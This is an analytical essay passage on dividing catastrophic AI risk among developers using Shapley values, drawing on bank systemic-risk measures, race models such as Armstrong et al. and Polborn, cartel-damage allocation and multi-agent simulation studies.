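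Similarity also affects a bank's share. In a system of 20 equal banks, Tarashev and colleagues raise ten banks' exposure to the common shock from 0.3 to 0.7 and leave the others at 0.5. When each bank has a 0.1% probability of default, the ten banks' share rises from 44% to 60%, and the system's expected shortfall rises from 4.0 to 6.8 cents.

A banking crisis usually requires several failures at once, so similarity between banks raises the total risk. One misaligned AI system might be enough for a catastrophe, and in that case a shared flaw lowers the total risk, as with GovAI's two risky models. If society could contain one rogue system but not two, a shared flaw would raise the risk, as it does for banks. With three systems that each have a 1% chance of going rogue, the risk that at least two do is 0.03% if they are independent and 1% if they share a flaw. A regulator would need to know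 which kind of catastrophe it faced before deciding whether to charge companies more for using the same technology.

### Averaging over rival models

Tarashev and colleagues mention that experts disagree about whether the weakness behind banking crises lies mainly in what banks own or in how they borrow, and about whether crises come from outside shocks or from the way trouble spreads between banks. Because the Shapley value is additive, a supervisor can give each model of a crisis a weight and average the shares.

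Suppose a supervisor of the ten-bank system cannot tell whether correlation is low or high and gives each case equal weight. The average value-at-risk is 14.85 cents. By contribution, the five small banks bear 31% of it, close to their share in either case. By participation they bear 52%, although their share is zero in one case and 100% in the other. The averaging is correct, but a supervisor using the participation figure would charge the small banks an amount that neither case supports.

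Averaging the values-at-risk from two models generally does not give the correct value-at-risk for a supervisor who thinks both models equally likely, because mixing the models changes which outcomes are the worst. Expected shortfall has the same problem, but the probability of a catastrophe does not, so averaging works better for AI risk. If a group of developers has a 2% risk of catastrophe under one credible model and 10% under another, a regulator who trusts the models equally should use 6%, and can average the developers' Shapley shares in the same way.

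Choosing the weights still requires judgement, and companies would lobby over them. The 2009 article also advises policymakers not to rely too heavily on exact estimates, and suggests sorting institutions into a few broad groups.

### Three ways to reach the same safety target

A supervisor can use the shares to set capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Tarashev and colleagues compare three rules that hold the system's expected shortfall at the same target. The first gives every bank the same probability of default, in the spirit of existing regulation. The second gives every bank the same Shapley share relative to its size, with shares calculated by contribution. The third minimises the system's total capital. The paper assumes that extra capital affects a bank only by making it less likely to default.

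| System | Equal probability of default | Equal Shapley shares | Least total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks differ only in exposure to the common shock | 4% | 3.8% | 3.78% |
| Large banks have low exposure, small banks high | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

The figures are total capital as a percentage of the system's assets. In the first system, the equal-share rule requires almost as little capital as the cheapest rule. In the second, it requires the most of the three rules. The large banks have large shares because of their size, so the equal-share rule requires more capital from them. The cheapest rule requires more from the small banks, because their exposure to the common shock makes an extra dollar of capital more effective there.

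Shapley shares may therefore not show where to demand the next safeguard. A share measures how much of the existing risk a bank accounts for, averaged over many groups of banks. The cheapest way to reduce the risk depends on how much the total would fall if one bank became slightly safer while the others stayed the same. Ranking banks by their shares can give a different order from ranking them by this reduction, and in the second system the two rankings put the burden on opposite groups of banks.

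### Orders of failure that cannot happen

The Shapley value averages over every order in which banks could fail, but some of those orders make no economic sense. If two banks hold the same assets and one has less capital, the weaker bank should fail first unless something like fraud brings down the other. In the Bank of England working paper *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (2012), Garratt, Webber and Willison weighted the orders by how likely they are, using a method that Shapley published in 1977.

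In the model, each bank holds domestic and foreign assets, and a shock is some mixture of losses on the two. A bank fails earlier if it holds more of the assets that the shock hits hardest, relative to its capital. A crisis begins when the failed banks hold more than half of the system's assets, and the bank whose failure brings the total above half is pivotal.

Garratt and colleagues' main example has three banks with 45%, 21% and 34% of the assets. Any two of them hold more than half, so the second bank to fail is always pivotal. As in the case of Paul's car, the ordinary Shapley value would give each bank a third. When Garratt and colleagues treat all mixtures of losses as equally likely, bank 2 never fails first, which rules out two of the six orders and changes the shares to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20.

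The largest share therefore goes to bank 2, the smallest, most diversified and best capitalised bank. The paper acknowledges that this may seem counter-intuitive. The measure is based on how often a bank would be the one to tip the system into crisis, given that a crisis happens, and not on how likely the bank is to fail. It is also sensitive to the definition of a crisis. If the failure of a fifth of the system's assets counted as a crisis, the first bank to fail would always be pivotal and bank 2's share would drop to zero.

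Weighting the orders unequally keeps efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition but gives up symmetry. The three banks have identical marginal contributions to every group but receive different shares, so the justification for those shares depends entirely on the model of when each bank fails.

For AI developers, the natural order would be the one in which they reach a dangerous capability. If three developers are perfect substitutes and create a total risk of T, a regulator who thought their chances of coming first were 60%, 30% and 10% would assign them 0.6T, 0.3T and 0.1T. This would satisfy some of the companies that complain about paying an equal share despite arriving late. But the charges would then depend on a forecast of the race, which each company would have a reason to dispute.

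### Links between banks

Banks also lend to each other, so one failure can cause the next. *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) extends the method to such links. Suppose bank L lends to bank K, and K's failure could cause L to fail. The participation approach assigns the extra risk entirely to L, because L's creditors suffer when it fails. The contribution approach splits it equally between L and K, because neither bank would create it alone.

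In one example, nine banks of equal size have a combined expected shortfall of 4.01% of the system's size when they do not lend to each other. The total rises to 4.95% if four of them lend to a commercial bank at the center of the network. The contribution method assigns 0.90% to the bank at the center and 0.56% to each lender. The participation method assigns 0.64% to the bank at the center and 0.66% to each lender, even though the bank at the center is the only one whose failure can spread.

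The two divisions contrast most sharply for a clearing house that stands between lenders and borrowers. It owes nothing to anyone outside the banking system, so its failure imposes no direct losses on the public and its share by participation is zero. Its share by contribution is 0.22%, because it connects banks that would otherwise have no link.

Drehmann and Tarashev assume that when a bank is missing, the remaining banks put the money they would have lent to it into a safe asset and borrow elsewhere what it would have lent to them. This is plausible for loans, but the corresponding assumption for AI, that the remaining developers carry on as before, is much more doubtful.

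### Why regulators chose a scorecard

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest banks on indicators rather than using Shapley shares. A summary of the original rules carried by Mondo Visione lists five kinds of indicator: size, links with other institutions, how hard the bank would be to replace, activity across borders, and complexity. Banks above a cut-off score must hold extra capital of 1% to 2.5%. The Committee added a 3.5% level, with no banks in it, to discourage banks from becoming more systemically important. Supervisors can use their judgement to place a bank in a different category from the one its score implies. The system is still in use, and the Basel Committee (2025) published details of that year's assessment in November.

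The Basel Committee justifies the scorecard by saying that it covers many dimensions of importance, is relatively simple, and is "more robust than currently available model-based measurement approaches" that rely on a few indicators or market variables. Drehmann and Tarashev, who are modellers themselves, acknowledge in *Systemic importance* that measures like theirs need a great deal of data and computation and are hard to explain to the public. A single bank also could not use them to manage its own importance, because it lacks information about the rest of the system.

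They then used data on 20 large banks to test whether simple indicators could replace the models. The contribution and participation measures differed by about 20% on average, and by 30% to 50% for nearly a third of the banks. Bank size still tracked both measures well, and a bank's lending to and borrowing from other banks added useful information.

However, that test assumed that every bank had the same 0.1% probability of failing from its own losses, on the premise that supervisors already control this. In their other paper, Drehmann and Tarashev used market-based estimates of each bank's probability of default. Without links between banks, the ranking by Shapley share almost matched the ranking by default probability, and size gave virtually no information about a bank's place in the Shapley ranking. Size is a good proxy only where regulation has already made banks about equally safe.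 Computing power would be a good proxy for AI developers' shares only if the developers were also about equally safe, but their safeguards differ greatly.

### Raising the chance of a catastrophe and being the one involved

For AI developers, every Shapley share in the earlier examples is based on contribution. Participation is the probability that a catastrophe happens and a particular developer's system is the one involved.

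In the two-developer example, A poses a 2% risk alone, B poses 4%, and together they pose 5%. In 1% of possible futures, either model alone would be enough for the attack. If the attacker would choose B's model in those futures, participation is 1% for A and 4% for B. If the attacker would choose A's, it is 2% and 3%. If both choices are equally likely, it is 1.5% and 3.5%, the same as the Shapley shares by contribution. So when one developer's system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the two methods agree if every system that could cause it is equally likely to be the one that does.

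The two divisions disagree when attackers prefer one model. In the example with risks of 1%, 3% and 6%, an attacker who always uses the most dangerous model would use C's, so C's participation is 6% and the others' is zero. If C improved its safeguards until its risk was 2.9%, the attacker would switch to B's model. The total would fall to 3%, while C's participation would fall from 6% to zero and B's would rise from zero to 3%. B would have done nothing to cause this change, much like the small banks when correlation rose. The shares by contribution change more gradually. C's would fall from 4.33 to 1.28 points, and B's would rise only from 1.33 to 1.38.

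The clearing house also has a counterpart among AI developers. Suppose company L publishes a tool that is harmless by itself but raises the risk from D's model from 1% to 3%. Investigators of a catastrophe would find D's model at the centre of it, so division by participation would assign all 3 points to D and none to L. This would give L no reason to think about what others might do with its tool. Division by contribution would assign 2 points to D and 1 to L.

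An insurer that covers each company only for catastrophes involving its own systems would have to base its prices on participation, as in banking. Participation is also easier to calculate because it depends only on the world as it is, with every developer present, so nobody has to estimate what the risk would be without some of them. The insurer would need to forecast which systems attackers would use and which would fail by themselves, and records of misuse attempts and accidents offer at least some evidence about both.

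## A race in which each developer changes how the others behave

To charge developers by contribution, a regulator has to estimate the risk in worlds where some of them are absent. The earlier examples removed a developer and left everyone else's conduct unchanged. In a race, the others' conduct would probably change too. A company with a rival close behind may test its models less and release them sooner than it would on its own, so removing the rival would also change the danger the company itself poses.

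Suppose A and B would each create a 1% risk alone, because each would take its time. When both exist, they rush, and the risk is 6%. Whichever joins first adds 1 percentage point and the other adds 5, so the Shapley shares are 3 points each. The leave-one-out charges are 5 points each and add up to 10.

The arithmetic is the same as when an attacker combines two models, but here the interaction is between the developers' decisions. Each rushed model might carry a separate 3% risk. A regulator that tested the two models together would find no interaction between them and conclude that closing A would lower the risk from 6% to 3%. But if B slowed down after A closed, the risk would fall to 1%.

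### Safety levels and the number of competitors

A formal race model can supply the missing values of v by predicting how much safety each company would choose against any given number of rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

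Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI turns out to be safe, which has probability s, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and is now more likely to cause a disaster when it does. Gain and cost balance at s = μ/(en), so

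$$P(\text{disaster})=1-\frac{\mu}{en}\quad\text{if }\mu<en$$

and zero otherwise. More teams always mean more risk once μ is below en. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the effect can reverse. Only teams with low capability then take risks, and when skill matters a lot, a larger field makes it less likely that such a team wins.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result in a different way. Its motivating case is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe follows if the loosest developer crosses a threshold that nobody knows. If there is no catastrophe, a looser developer is more likely to win the prize, and a parameter α measures how much looseness helps. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one could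 relax to match it without adding any risk, so in equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its choice alone, all of them choose the same level. That level depends only on the developer that values winning most.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk in the safest equilibrium with N developers is

$$p(N)=\left[1+\frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

where π is the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. At π = 0.1, a developer would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe for ten extra points of winning. The formulas in the two papers give these risks:

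| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown (μ = 1, e = 1) | Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | Polborn (α = 3, π = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 50% | 3% | 6.7% |
| Three | 66.7% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Five | 80% | 1.3% | 4.5% |

A lone developer has no competitors, so it takes full precautions in both models. In Polborn's model, the worst case is two developers. With more developers, slightly loosening precautions is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for each of them.

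With three of Polborn's developers, the total risk is 6.06%. Removing any one of them would raise it to 6.67%, so each has a leave-one-out charge of −0.61 points. A regulator relying on those charges would credit all three with reducing the risk. Each developer's stand-alone charge is zero. Its Shapley share is 2.02 points, the average of the 0, 6.67 and −0.61 points it adds by joining first, second or third.

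Later work mostly finds that extra competitors raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. In Gan's model, each additional lab makes the others race harder if the industry's hazard at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

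Gan's main scenario also shows that stand-alone charges can miss most of the risk in a race. In that scenario, a common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 4.1%. A lone lab that held the whole industry's stake would have the same incentives as the three labs under that rule, so its stand-alone charge would be 4.1 points. Three such charges add up to 12.3 points, whereas the three Shapley shares of 25 points each add up to the full 75.

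Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of a catastrophe does not restrain developers from racing. If a rival is going to deploy anyway, a company that waits will suffer the same catastrophe as a company that deploys, so only the prize affects its decision. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk itself, and fear of that holds it back to some extent. The two differ on whether the rival's danger is already there whatever the company does. Tan's argument uses the replaceability objection to predict how companies will behave, and if they believe the objection, the prediction comes true.

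### Races with more than one outcome

Even a complete race model may not give a single value for v(S). In Polborn's model, total recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would lose the contest without reducing the risk. If total recklessness carries a 20% risk, two developers could settle at a risk of either 6.7% or 20%.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same ambiguity between two firms that can either race or advance only as fast as safety does, which they call pacing. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one of their examples, the leading firm slows down and waits for its rival to catch up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced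 from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do.

A second firm can even make restraint possible. A firm's profit in this model grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, so two firms that advance together gain less from each step than one firm would alone. If the hazard beyond the safety threshold is constant and the same profit rule applies to a lone firm, that firm would race throughout the intermediate range. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk over the period a risk budget covers. Then v is 20 for either firm alone. If the two firms race, v is also 20 for both together, so they are perfect substitutes with shares of 10 points each. If they pace, v for both together is zero, so there is no risk to divide, and each firm's leave-one-out charge is −20. I would not put much weight on this, since Fudenberg and Koh chose the profit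 rule to simplify the analysis, but it shows that we can't assume fewer developers always means less risk.

A regulator can see which outcome the companies have reached in the grand coalition, but for every smaller group it has to guess the outcome, or assign each possible outcome a probability and average over them.

### A harmless company that hurries its rival

A developer can add risk without having a dangerous model. Suppose A alone would create a 4% risk and C alone none, but the risk with both is 6%. C might sell a well-protected product that takes customers from A, and A might respond by releasing its own models early. C adds nothing if it joins first and 2 percentage points if it joins second, so its Shapley share is the average, 1 point, and A's is 5. C is not a null player, even though its own products would pass every safety test. Dividing the risk by participation would assign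 all 6 points to A.

C has a reasonable complaint, because A decided to rush and C only competed. *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages* (Napel and Welter, 2017) applies the Shapley value to price-fixing and sets out the usual conditions for holding someone responsible for a harm: the person acted wrongly, the act caused the harm, and the harm resulted from what was wrong about the act. C meets only the second condition. Its point of risk is real, and a regulator deciding whether to admit another competitor should count it, but penalizing C for it would amount to fining a company for selling a good product.

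### A company that makes the field safer

A developer's entry can also lower the total risk. Suppose A alone would create a 6% risk, C alone 1%, and both together 4%, perhaps because A adopts safeguards that C has developed. C adds 1 percentage point if it joins first and removes 2 if it joins second, so its share is the average, −0.5. A adds 6 or 3, so its share is 4.5, more than the whole risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* interprets a negative share similarly, as a sign that a risk factor fell when attackers gained access to AI.

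C reduces A's risk by 2 points but is credited with only half a point, because it also adds some risk of its own and splits the credit for the improvement with A. If companies paid in proportion to their shares, C would receive money. If a regulator refused to pay C and set its share to zero, the charges would add up to 4.5 points for a risk of 4. The regulator could lower A's charge to 4, but then A would get the whole benefit of C's work.

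Paying C requires someone to verify the 6%, which is the risk in a world that never happened. Each percentage point added to that figure moves half a point of charge from C to A. C therefore has a reason to claim that A would have been reckless without its help, and A has a reason to say it would have been careful anyway. This conflict is useful up to a point, because each side will look for evidence against the other. Auditors with access to A's records could establish when A adopted C's safeguards and whether it was already building its own.

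Establishing that C calmed the race would be much harder. In Gan's model, when one lab restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly, and their response depends on how the prize is divided. Most of any credit a company claims for its restraint would therefore be uncertain. The same company may also have sped A up by competing with it. Competitive pressure leaves fewer records than a published safety method, so an audit would tend to find the helpful effects and miss the harmful ones. Many AI developers say that their presence makes the field safer, and most of them would apply for credit. It seems better to set negative shares to zero, accept that the charges will then slightly exceed the total, and reward safety work separately when others demonstrably use it.

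### What it means for a developer to be absent

All these numbers depend on what happens to a developer when it is left out of a coalition. One could assume that it never existed, or that it stops now but its published research and the habits its rivals learned from it remain. One could also assume that it closes and its staff and chips move to competitors, or that it stays in business but meets a safety standard.

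Suppose that A and B together create a 6% risk. The figures below are invented, and each row describes the same two companies in the same actual world.

| Meaning of absence | Risk without B | Risk without A | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company never existed | 4% | 1% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| It stops now | 5% | 3% | 4 | 2 |
| Its staff and chips move to the other company | 5% | 4% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
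| It stays but meets a safety standard | 5% | 2% | 4.25 | 1.25 |

If each company is assessed as though the other had never existed, A is four times as dangerous as B. If A closed and its resources went to B, B would become nearly as dangerous as A is now, so this assumption brings their shares of the risk closer together. A regulator considering closing A should want this second forecast, because A's engineers would have to work somewhere. B could still fairly object that it is being held responsible for what A's engineers would do if they worked for B.

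If both companies met the safety standard, they would still create a 0.5% risk, so the shares in that row divide only the other 5.5 percentage points. The tort cases use the same kind of baseline, in which each absent wrongdoer is assumed to take reasonable care.

The analyst also has to specify what standard an "absent" lab meets. Gan calculates that if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs would still be racing. If "absent" means meeting only this safety requirement, three equal labs divide 21.4 percentage points of risk and bear about 7 each. If it also means following the common rule on research, they divide 70.9 points and bear almost 24 each. The difference matters in practice because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety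 controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

The correct meaning of absence depends on the purpose. "It never existed" suits a historian asking how the present danger arose. The regulator needs the version in which resources move when deciding on a closure, and the version with a standard when penalising carelessness. It is a mistake to mix them, for example by taking A's risk from a world where B never existed and B's from a world where A has just closed.

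### Deriving the coalition risks from a model, as in cartel cases

Competition law offers a precedent for calculating v(S) when the other firms react. When companies secretly agree to raise prices, EU law makes them jointly and severally liable to their customers. They must divide the damages among themselves according to their "relative responsibility for the harm", but the 2014 directive leaves the method of measuring this to national law.

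Napel and Welter measure it with the Shapley value, where v(S) is the extra amount a customer would have paid if only the firms in S had fixed prices. The other firms stay in the market, obey the law and set their most profitable prices given what the cartel charges.

In their example, firms 1 and 2 sell close substitutes and firm 3 sells something less similar. From assumed costs and demand, Napel and Welter calculate the prices under full competition, under a cartel of all three, and under every smaller cartel. These are the overcharges on one unit of firm 1's product:

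| Firms that fix prices | Overcharge |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 28.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.73 |
| All three | 37.49 |

One firm alone cannot form a cartel, so its v is zero. The Shapley shares of the overcharge per unit are 17.2 for firm 1, 16.8 for firm 2 and 3.5 for firm 3. If a customer bought ten units from firm 1 and recovered the overcharge of 375 from firm 2, firm 2 could reclaim about 172 from firm 1 and 35 from firm 3. Dividing the overcharge in proportion to the firms' revenues during the cartel would have assigned 35% of it to firm 3, which did little to raise this price, and only 19% to firm 1.

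The same steps work with a race model. Suppose three of Polborn's developers race with α = 3, and C wants the prize three times as much as A and B do, so its π is 0.3 and theirs is 0.1. Each developer alone creates no risk. A and B together create 6.67%, either of them with C creates 16.36%, and all three create 15.38%. The Shapley shares are 8.36 percentage points for C and 3.51 each for A and B. If C were like the others, each share would be 2.02 points. A and B have larger shares here because C's eagerness leads them to loosen their own restrictions. The leave-one-out charges for A and B are again negative, at −0.98 points each.

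The cartel precedent is weaker than it looks in one respect, because economists can estimate demand and costs from years of sales and check a model against prices before and after the cartel, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18-month period of rapid progress from another group's scenario. If that period were shorter than about 13 months, the model could no longer explain why labs would choose the research effort it assumes. A court might accept a disputed demand curve because both sides' experts agree on the method, but experts are some way from agreeing on how to model a race.

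### When the absent developers organise among themselves

When two or more firms are outside S, they might also act together. Napel and Welter mention in a footnote that firms which refused to join one cartel might have formed another. They leave this for future research and doubt that courts would consider offences more complicated than the ones that took place. AI developers that stayed out of a race might also cooperate, but in a benign way, such as by pooling their work in a joint project.

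Game theorists call a race like this a game with externalities. In an ordinary game, v gives one number for each coalition. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (Skibski, 2019) defines the broader kind, in which the number also depends on how the remaining players have grouped themselves. A partition function lists a value for every coalition under every such grouping.

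Suppose that the developers in S carry on as they do now, while the others follow a safety standard. The risk is 10% if A, B and C all carry on, 7% if only A and B or only A and C do, 3% if only B and C do, and 1% if only B or only C does. If only A carries on, the risk depends on whether B and C work together. If they run separate careful projects, A has a comfortable lead and the risk is 2%. If they pool their resources, A faces a strong rival and rushes, and the risk is 5%.

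Skibski lists five established ways to extend the Shapley value to such games, and four of them first reduce the partition function to an ordinary v and then apply the usual formula. They differ in which arrangement of the outsiders they use:

| Extension | What it assumes about B and C | Value used for A alone | A's share | Shares of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free value | They stay separate | 2% | 5 | 2.5 each |
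| McQuillin value | They pool | 5% | 6 | 2 each |
| Stochastic Shapley value | Average, with more weight on larger groups | 3.5% | 5.5 | 2.25 each |
| Hu-Yang value | Average, with more weight on separate groups | 3.2% | 5.4 | 2.3 each |

*Steady Marginality* (2011) describes the first two as the extremes among these approaches, because one ignores all the effects of outsiders joining together and the other includes all of them. The fifth extension, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, does not reduce the game to an ordinary one.

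Shapley's axioms do not determine a single division of the risk when developers affect one another's behavior. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) proves that the four axioms give a unique value once a marginal contribution is defined, but different definitions give different values. The definitions differ in what they assume a developer does when it is absent from a coalition. It might work alone or join another group, and which it does can change the risk that remains.

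Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, extend the balanced contributions property, that any two players affect each other's shares equally, to these games and show that it leads to the stochastic Shapley value. Someone who defends the ordinary Shapley value because it has this property therefore has a reason to prefer A's share of 5.5. But the averaging weights come from the mathematics, not from evidence about whether B and C would really pool. If a regulator knew that B and C had already drafted an agreement to pool, it would have good reason to use 5% and assign A the full 6 points.

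## What it takes to compute the shares: a cyberattack risk model and simulated agents

Nobody can observe how much risk would remain if only some of today's AI developers existed. But researchers have calculated Shapley values for risks involving AI by choosing players they can switch on and off. In one case the players are factors in a model of cyberattacks, and in another they are the actions of simulated agents.

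### Dividing a rise in cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing to state espionage. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Factor j has a baseline value Bⱼ, with little or no use of AI, and a value Uⱼ with AI. The factors in a coalition z take their values with AI, and the rest keep their baseline values:

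$$f(z)=\log\Bigl(\prod_{j\in z}U_j\prod_{k\notin z}B_k\Bigr)$$

Adding factor i to the coalition multiplies the damage by Uᵢ/Bᵢ, whichever factors are already in it. The logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition, so the factor adds the same amount in every order and its share is

$$\phi_i=\log\frac{U_i}{B_i}$$

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, raises the probability of success by half, raises the damage per success by a fifth, and leaves the number of attempts per attacker unchanged. Total damage rises 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, attackers account for 54% of the rise, success for 32%, damage per success for 14%, and attempts for none of it.

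With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The main driver varied across scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The estimators thought more attempts would run into practical limits, such as a shortage of infrastructure and a higher risk of attracting the police.

The inputs were uncertain. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Some factors had negative shares. The language models' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline ranges, which lowered the averages. The negative shares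 could therefore come partly from how the estimators expressed uncertainty. The paper calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

It adds that the logarithmic form avoids a problem with some Shapley analyses, in which a necessary factor gets too little credit because the rule splits the credit with other factors. Suppose AI triples each of three factors, raising the damage from 1 to 27. Reversing any one of these changes would remove 18 of the 26 added units, but each factor's ordinary Shapley share is only 8.67. On the logarithmic scale, each factor's share is log 3, which correctly implies that reversing its change would divide the damage by three.

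When the paper converts the shares into percentages, however, a factor's percentage falls if AI improves another factor, even if the first factor's own gain stays the same. The percentages also use absolute values, so if AI doubled the number of attackers and halved their success rate, the two factors would get 50% and −50% even though the total risk would not change.

Developers don't fit this form. With no developers, the risk they add is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The factor by which a company multiplies the risk also depends on which other companies are present. If two companies are perfect substitutes, the first one counted adds their entire contribution to the risk and the second adds nothing.

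### Attributing a crash to simulated actions

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* uses simulations in which language models act as workers and consumers in an economy, traders in a financial market, or users of a social network. An event is extreme when a measure of risk, such as the volatility of the market index, crosses a threshold that experts set. Each player in the Shapley calculation is one agent's action at one time step.

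To calculate v(S), the program reruns the simulation, replaying the actions in S exactly and replacing every other action with one that experts have labelled safe. The state of the market or economy then evolves by its usual rules. An agent whose action is left out of S is therefore still present but acts harmlessly, which is also the baseline in tort law. The agents whose actions are replayed cannot respond to the change, whereas developers in a race would.

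An average run of the economy has 10 agents and about 34 time steps, or roughly 340 actions, which makes more than 10¹⁰⁰ coalitions, so the researchers estimated the shares by random sampling, with a sample size of 1,000. They checked the method on cases with 20 actions, where a computer can go through all of the roughly one million coalitions. Sampled and exact shares had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the proportions are identical.

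Adding up the shares by agent showed that a minority of agents usually accounted for much of the risk. Adding them up by time step showed that most of the risk in the simulated economy had usually built up well before the extreme event, while in the simulated market and social network it mostly appeared just before.

To test the shares, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. In the market simulation run with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten actions lowered the risk by 60%, compared with 22% for the best alternative method and 1% for actions picked at random. The Shapley method did best in 24 of 30 such comparisons. In some settings, though, its scores did not reliably predict the effect of replacing actions. In the economy simulation run with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%, although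 the other methods did even worse.

Each agent's total also depends on what counts as a player. When the players are actions, an agent that acts more often is like a company that has split into more subsidiaries, and its total can rise or fall for the same reasons.

### Blame that rises when the outcome does not get worse

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) asked which properties a division of blame among cooperating agents can have. They divide the gap between the agents' actual result and the best possible one. A group's value is how much its members could improve the result by changing their behavior while the others acted as before.

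They add a property called performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's blame not rise if it alone changes its conduct and the result is at least as good as before. They prove that no rule can satisfy this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition.

An example with two developers shows that performance monotonicity can conflict with the Shapley value's null player, symmetry and efficiency axioms. Suppose C's model poses a 6% risk, B's poses none, and an attacker will use the more dangerous one. B is a null player, so its share of the risk is zero. B then drops its safeguards until its model is as dangerous as C's. The total risk is still 6%, so performance monotonicity keeps B's share at zero. But B and C are now identical, so symmetry and efficiency require each to have a share of 3 percentage points.

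The Shapley value should violate performance monotonicity in this case, because B has done what a regulator wants to discourage. The companies' marginal-risk clauses rest on much the same idea as performance monotonicity.

A developer's share can rise even when it lowers the total risk. Suppose A alone poses a 1% risk, B alone 4%, and both together 5%, so A's share is 1 percentage point. A then replaces its product with one that would pose a 3% risk alone but draws users away from B's more dangerous model, and the total falls to 4.5%. A's share rises to 1.75 points, so A would pay more if it paid in proportion to its share.

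Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation where one agent steers across a grid of hazards and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the second agent's blame was not lowest when it understood the first agent correctly and intervened as well as it could. Under the leave-one-out charge, it was. But in another test, where at least two of four agents had to change course before anything improved, the leave-one-out charge assigned no blame to anyone.

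The Banzhaf index also failed that second test. It averages the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but weights every coalition equally. Each agent is decisive in three of the eight coalitions of the others, so the four scores add up to 1.5 times the shortfall. The paper's own compromise, called average participation, divides the improvement each group of agents could achieve equally among that group's pivotal members, then averages over all groups. It satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity, but in this test it would assign only 11/15 of the shortfall, and a regulator with a risk budget could not leave more than a quarter of the risk uncounted.

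### Running the system again

These calculations work because the researchers have the whole system in a computer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general method as changing a system, running it again, and measuring each part's contribution by the difference in value. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this method to failed runs of a single AI agent, resampling one step at a time and checking how the distribution of outcomes changes.

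The cyberattack model works similarly but doesn't simulate behaviour. It is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which each step of an attack depends on earlier ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends such networks because they make the causal structure explicit and related mathematics can be used to predict the effects of intervening in it. The paper also warns that as the networks grow, it becomes hard to calculate with them and to estimate their probabilities.

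To compute Shapley shares for AI developers, a regulator would need the risk from every possible coalition. Seven developers can form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty coalitions and arrive in 7! = 5,040 orders. Only the coalition of all seven exists, and even its risk is an estimate. Nobody has observed the other 126. Data from earlier years can't directly replace them, because when fewer companies were building advanced AI, their models were also weaker. Leave-one-out charges would require the risks of only eight coalitions, and stand-alone charges seven.

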